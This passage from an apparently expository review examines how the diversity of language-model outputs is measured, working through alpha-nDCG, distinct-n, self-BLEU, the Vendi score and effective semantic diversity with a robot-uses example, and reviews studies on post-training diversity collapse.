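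To improve quality, Ismayilzada and colleagues trained some of their models with scores from the same Skywork reward model that *NoveltyBench* uses. This creates a different independence problem, because higher utility for these models could mean either better answers or a closer match to what the reward model scores highly.

Ismayilzada and colleagues call utility "quality", as do Franceschelli and Musolesi. The name is misleading because repetition lowers utility even if every answer is excellent. In Ismayilzada and colleagues' own tests, a model that had only learned to imitate highly rated responses had the worst quality, but it had the highest utility on *NoveltyBench*. The two evaluations used different prompts and reward models, so repetition is only one possible reason for the different rankings.

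In 320 comparisons on a sentence-completion task, participants preferred the most successful version's answers to those of every model it was compared with, including GPT-4o. But they saw only one answer from each model at a time, so the comparisons don't show whether they would find ten answers from the same model different from one another. Asking people to group the answers from each trained model would test this directly, without the classifier or the reward model.

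## One set of outputs under several metrics

Suppose a researcher asks each of two models for one use of robots in four separate conversations. The reference list has four subtopics: spot-welding (A), pipe-laying (B), tracking inventory (C) and loading memory tapes (D). Model 1 answers A, A, B, E, where E is milking cows, a real use missing from the list. Model 2 answers A, B, B, A. The table gives the scores for both sets, with α at 0.5, patience at 0.8 and a quality of 1 for every answer.

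| Metric | Model 1: A, A, B, E | Model 2: A, B, B, A | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtopic recall | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Alpha-DCG | 1.815 | 2.096 | Model 2 |
| Distinct answers | 3 | 2 | Model 1 |
| Utility | 0.729 | 0.610 | Model 1 |

Subtopic recall ties because both models cover A and B and miss C and D. It ignores E and all repetition.

Alpha-DCG is alpha-nDCG without the division by the ideal ranking's score. Model 1's gains are 1, 0.5, 1 and 0, and model 2's are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Model 2 scores higher because it gives B one place earlier and gets half credit for its second A in fourth position, where model 1 gets nothing for E. When α is 1, which removes all credit for repetition, model 2 still leads, 1.63 to 1.50, because of the earlier B.

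The last two scores come from Zhang and colleagues' *NoveltyBench* and use no reference list. Milking cows counts as a third answer because it differs from the other two. Utility weights the four positions at 0.339, 0.271, 0.217 and 0.173 and counts only new answers. Model 1 gets the first, third and fourth weights, and model 2 gets the first two.

### What would an ideal set of answers contain?

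To turn alpha-DCG into alpha-nDCG, the researcher needs the best possible set of four answers. The table shows four candidates.

| Answers allowed in the ideal set | Ideal alpha-DCG | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those the two models gave | 2.096 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| One listed subtopic per answer | 2.562 | 0.709 | 0.818 |
| Two listed subtopics per answer | 4.193 | 0.433 | 0.500 |
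| All four subtopics in every answer | 5.977 | 0.304 | 0.351 |

The documents in a collection determine the ideal ranking, though it may be hard to compute. The ranking can include a page that covers all four uses only if the collection contains one, and assessors can find any such page.

A generator has no fixed set of possible outputs. The first row pools the systems' outputs, as TREC does, and gives model 2 a perfect score although none of those outputs mentions inventory or tapes. If a third model answered C, the ideal would rise to 2.346 and model 2's score would fall to 0.893, even though its answers hadn't changed. The other rows don't depend on which models take part, but they assume that a model could write the answers in question.

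The second row is a reasonable choice when the user asks for one use, and the last row is reasonable when the user asks for an overview. But the last row's ideal is four copies of the same comprehensive answer, and the three repeats contribute a third of its total.

Dividing both models' scores by the same number can't change which model wins on one prompt, but it can change which wins on average over several. Model 2 leads by 0.110 with the second denominator and by 0.047 with the fourth. If model 1 led by 0.08 on another prompt, model 2 would win the average over the two prompts with the second denominator, and model 1 would win it with the fourth. Reporting alpha-DCG without normalising avoids having to choose an ideal, but then prompts with long subtopic lists dominate the average.

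### Order, missing subtopics, errors and padding

The order of the samples has no meaning, but model 1's alpha-DCG ranges from 1.31 to 1.88 depending on how its four answers are ordered. Averaged over all orders, alpha-DCG is 1.68 for model 1 and 2.07 for model 2, so the order did not cause model 2's lead. The average utilities are 0.80 and 0.59, respectively. Subtopic recall and the number of distinct answers don't depend on order.

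Omitting milking cows from the list matters more. If the assessor adds it, subtopic recall becomes 0.6 for model 1 and 0.4 for model 2, and model 1 moves ahead on alpha-DCG, 2.246 to 2.096. Gienapp and colleagues distinguish between judging a statement by itself and comparing it with reference material. Only the first kind of judgement can give credit to a valid but unlisted answer. Updating the list after reading the outputs would also give it credit, but each new model could then add answers that lower the scores of older models, as adding milking cows lowers model 2's score here.

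Now suppose E is a use that no robot has ever had. Subtopic recall and alpha-DCG stay the same, and model 1 still has three distinct answers. Model 1's utility depends on whether the reward model scores E lower for the error. If E's quality is 0, that utility falls to 0.556, below model 2's. The two models tie when E's quality is 0.31.

Padding can also raise scores on metrics that use a list of subtopics. A third model that names all four uses in every answer gets a subtopic recall of 1 and an alpha-DCG of 5.977, far above the other two models. But it has only one distinct answer and the lowest utility, 0.339. The third model is the best for somebody who asks once and wants an overview, but its answers don't meet a request for a single idea.

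### Metrics that compare outputs with each other

Many researchers avoid reference lists entirely and measure how much a model's outputs resemble one another. Three common metrics do this in different ways.

Distinct-n, the simplest, comes from Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, who wanted to stop chat systems from replying "I don't know" to everything. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and

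distinct-n = different n-grams in the outputs ÷ all n-grams in the outputs

Self-BLEU, from *Texygen* (2018), adapts BLEU, a translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in reference texts. It scores each output using the other outputs as references and averages the scores, so a high self-BLEU means low diversity. The maximum n-gram length can change which system looks most repetitive. In *Texygen*'s results, LeakGAN was the most repetitive of six systems with sequences of up to two words, but TextGAN was the most repetitive with up to three.

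Both metrics measure wording, which can be misleading even in tiny examples:

| Two outputs | Different uses? | Distinct-1 | Self-BLEU, single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Robots weld pipes", "Robots lay pipes" | Yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "Robots weld pipes", "Machines join tubes" | No | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Both metrics rate the second pair as more diverse, although it repeats one idea.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a metric that works with any measure of similarity, including one based on meaning. Usually a language model converts each output to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two outputs is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The similarities of all pairs form a square matrix. Its eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, show how the outputs divide among separate directions of meaning. If the scaled eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂ and so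 on,

Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ · ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score is an effective number of different outputs. Suppose the similarity is 1 for two answers about the same use and 0 otherwise. Model 1's nonzero eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the shares of A, B and E. Its Vendi score is 2.83, slightly below 3 because A appears twice. Model 2's eigenvalues are 1/2 and 1/2, so its score is 2. If welding and pipe-laying had a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0, model 2's score would fall to 1.75. Because the score depends on how similarity is measured, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only under the same embedding model.

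*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds an order parameter that controls how much rare outputs count. At order 0, the score is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, so model 1 gets 3 and model 2 gets 2, which match their numbers of distinct answers. At infinite order, the score depends only on the largest eigenvalue, and both models get 2. Whether model 1 wins or ties therefore depends on the order. The paper recommends low orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

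*Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) shows a similar disagreement between metrics in text from models trained repeatedly on their own output. In one setting, an entropy measure that counts rare and common items equally fell by 0.81 bits after nine rounds, while one that emphasises common items rose by 0.94 bits. Distinct-2 and distinct-3 barely changed. Self-BLEU showed no consistent change when the text was split at line breaks, but it fell in all five runs when the text was split into blocks of 50 tokens.

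Length also distorts these scores. According to *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022), distinct scores fall sharply as texts get longer, even if the underlying word distribution stays the same, because a longer text has more chances to reuse common words. Its adjusted version, EAD, compares the number of different n-grams with the number expected for that length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) notes that most diversity metrics favour short texts but that one, DSI, favours long ones. Padding an answer with filler can thus lower one score and raise another. To control for this, the paper ranks each text against others of the same length.

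### Testing the metrics on form and content

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) tested how well such metrics detect differences in content. Crowdworkers wrote five responses to the same prompt, as different in content and structure as possible. They then rephrased one of those responses five times. A good metric should score the first set higher than the second. For each of three tasks, Tevet and Berant collected 100 sets of each kind and had ten other workers rate the diversity of each set from 1 to 5.

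The correct class for each set is therefore determined by the instruction given to the writers, and human ratings are one of the methods being tested. The table shows the share of sets that each method classifies correctly with the best single cut-off. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Method | Story endings | Replies to Reddit comments | Completions of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n, averaged over n from 1 to 5 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
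| Sentence-BERT, based on embeddings | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Human ratings | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Tevet and Berant conclude that people are substantially better than any automatic metric. That holds for two of the tasks, but on Reddit replies the gap between people and Sentence-BERT is only two points. The cut-offs also slightly inflate every method's results, because Tevet and Berant chose them on the same sets they were classifying.

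A second test used responses that language models generated at 100 different temperatures. Distinct-n tracked temperature more closely than human ratings did, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes a text's form and has less effect on its content. If they are right, a researcher who validates a metric by raising the temperature mainly learns whether the metric detects new wording.

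They also released McDiv, a benchmark of 6,000 sets. In half of the benchmark, they balanced the two kinds of set so that distinct-n could not distinguish them. On 200 sets per task from this harder half, the correlation with the correct labels was between 0.60 and 0.75 for Sentence-BERT and between 0.70 and 0.84 for human ratings. They did not test self-BLEU, and the Vendi score didn't exist yet.

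Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested both. They had models write sets of four sentences that had to include given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set, and they checked how often each metric matched GPT-4o's choice of the more diverse set. The figures below are for sentences by GPT-4 Turbo. In the low-quality sets, the sentences made no sense or had shuffled words.

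| Metric | All pairs | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, up to three words | 48.4% | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Distinct-4 | 64.0% | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| Vendi score with n-grams | 49.0% | 73.4% | 28.8% |
| Vendi score with embeddings | 79.3% | 77.7% | 80.6% |

The two Vendi rows use the same formula, so the large gap between them on low-quality text comes entirely from the similarity measure. On good sentences the gap is only four points.

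The low-quality column is weaker evidence than the others. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala found that people agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time, but they checked this only on high-quality pairs, and their prompt told GPT-4o not to treat nonsense as diverse. The average Vendi score with embeddings was higher for nonsensical sentences (2.63) than for ordinary ones (2.01). *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that noisy or irrelevant content can raise semantic diversity, and recommends that texts meet a basic standard of quality first.

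Later tests still find differences between the kinds of metric. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), scores from an LLM judge, embeddings and n-grams ranked five methods of generating creative text in broadly similar orders. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.60 to 0.65, which means that two rankings typically disagreed on the order of about two of the ten pairs of methods. The n-gram scores were already near their maximum for sets that the judge rated 2 or 3 out of 5, so they could rise only slightly for better sets.

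Embeddings can also miss some differences. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) finds that the usual metrics don't reliably detect whether two solutions to a maths problem take different approaches. An LLM judge built for this task agreed with human labels 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 80% of the time.

Sentence-BERT also remains a strong baseline on Tevet and Berant's data. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) includes a metric that measures how predictable each response becomes once a language model has read the earlier ones. This metric was between 3.7% and 21.0% less accurate than Sentence-BERT. According to the paper, the harder half of McDiv has a flaw that affects metrics of this kind. Its low-diversity sets often rephrase one dramatic ending, and that ending may be harder for a language model to predict than several ordinary ones.

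### Diversity among outputs of sufficient quality

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, build the quality requirement into the metric. Their effective semantic diversity is

different valid outputs ÷ all outputs

In the robot example, model 1 scores 3/4 if E is true and 2/4 if E is invented. Model 2 scores 2/4 either way.

They tested it on 108 open-ended programming prompts, with 32 programs per prompt from each model. The prompts describe an input, such as a list of numbers, but don't say what the program should do with it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs are equivalent if they return the same results on all the test inputs. These checks need no judge, but the standard for validity is low, since a program that always returns 7 is valid.

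Shypula and colleagues also define a version that counts pairs of different outputs, because the simple share tends to fall as the number of samples grows. This version counts a pair with one valid and one invalid program as different. If 16 of 32 programs crash and the other 16 all do the same thing, 52% of the pairs count as different, although the model has produced only one working idea. The simple share would be 1/32, or 3%.

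For 100 story prompts, an LLM judge rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories. A pair's score multiplies the two quality ratings by the difference between the stories, so a weak story always lowers it. The next table shows Shypula and colleagues' results for models built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three ways of prompting. The base model was trained only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and the last row adds reinforcement learning.

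| Version | Quality | Difference, ignoring quality | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 |
| SFT | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |

The base model looks the most diverse under metrics that ignore quality and the least diverse under metrics that account for it, which supports Shypula and colleagues' main argument.

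They also conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning produce more effective diversity than SFT. In their statistical tests, reinforcement learning has a large advantage for stories, of 2.76 standard deviations, but the averages in their appendix contradict this. Over the nine matched comparisons, SFT averages 19.4 and reinforcement learning 18.7, and SFT scores higher in five. DPO's average is almost identical to SFT's. For stories, training on preferences therefore seems to have raised quality about as much as it reduced variety.

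For programs, the paper reports an advantage of 2.49 standard deviations for reinforcement learning over SFT. Among valid programs only, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models, so the gain came from having more programs that run. The paper is inconsistent about whether it measured this gain with the simple share or the pairwise version. Under the pairwise version, replacing a crashed program with a copy of a working one raises the score when fewer than half of the programs work.

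*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) measures quality with precision and diversity with recall. It found that fine-tuning with human feedback raised precision and lowered recall. Separate scores don't give a single ranking of models, but they make this trade-off visible. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) trains models on quality and semantic diversity together and reports more diversity without a loss of quality.

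Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much of the lost diversity came from removing errors. They followed versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, through each stage of training and sampled 16 outputs per prompt. On six tasks with checkable answers, they computed the average distance between embeddings for all outputs and for correct outputs only. If training had only removed errors, the correct outputs would have stayed as varied as before.

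| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

These shares are approximate because the calculation needs at least two correct outputs per prompt. It excludes hard prompts more often for the weaker base model, so the two stages are compared on slightly different sets of prompts.

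On story prompts, the version trained to reason before answering produced better stories than the base model in more than 97% of comparisons. Its lexical diversity, measured with EAD, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher using only one of these metrics would report either a large gain or a large loss in diversity, depending on the metric.

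Karouzos and colleagues also connect diversity to majority voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers as the final one. On school-level maths problems, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the reasoning model's by only 0.4. The reasoning model had little to gain because it was already right 93% of the time. Two versions with about 49% accuracy on algebra make a fairer comparison. The one with twice as much diversity among its correct outputs gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. But voting compares only final answers, so different explanations of the same correct answer can't help directly. The larger gain probably came from wrong answers that disagreed with one another, which a diversity score computed only on correct outputs doesn't measure.
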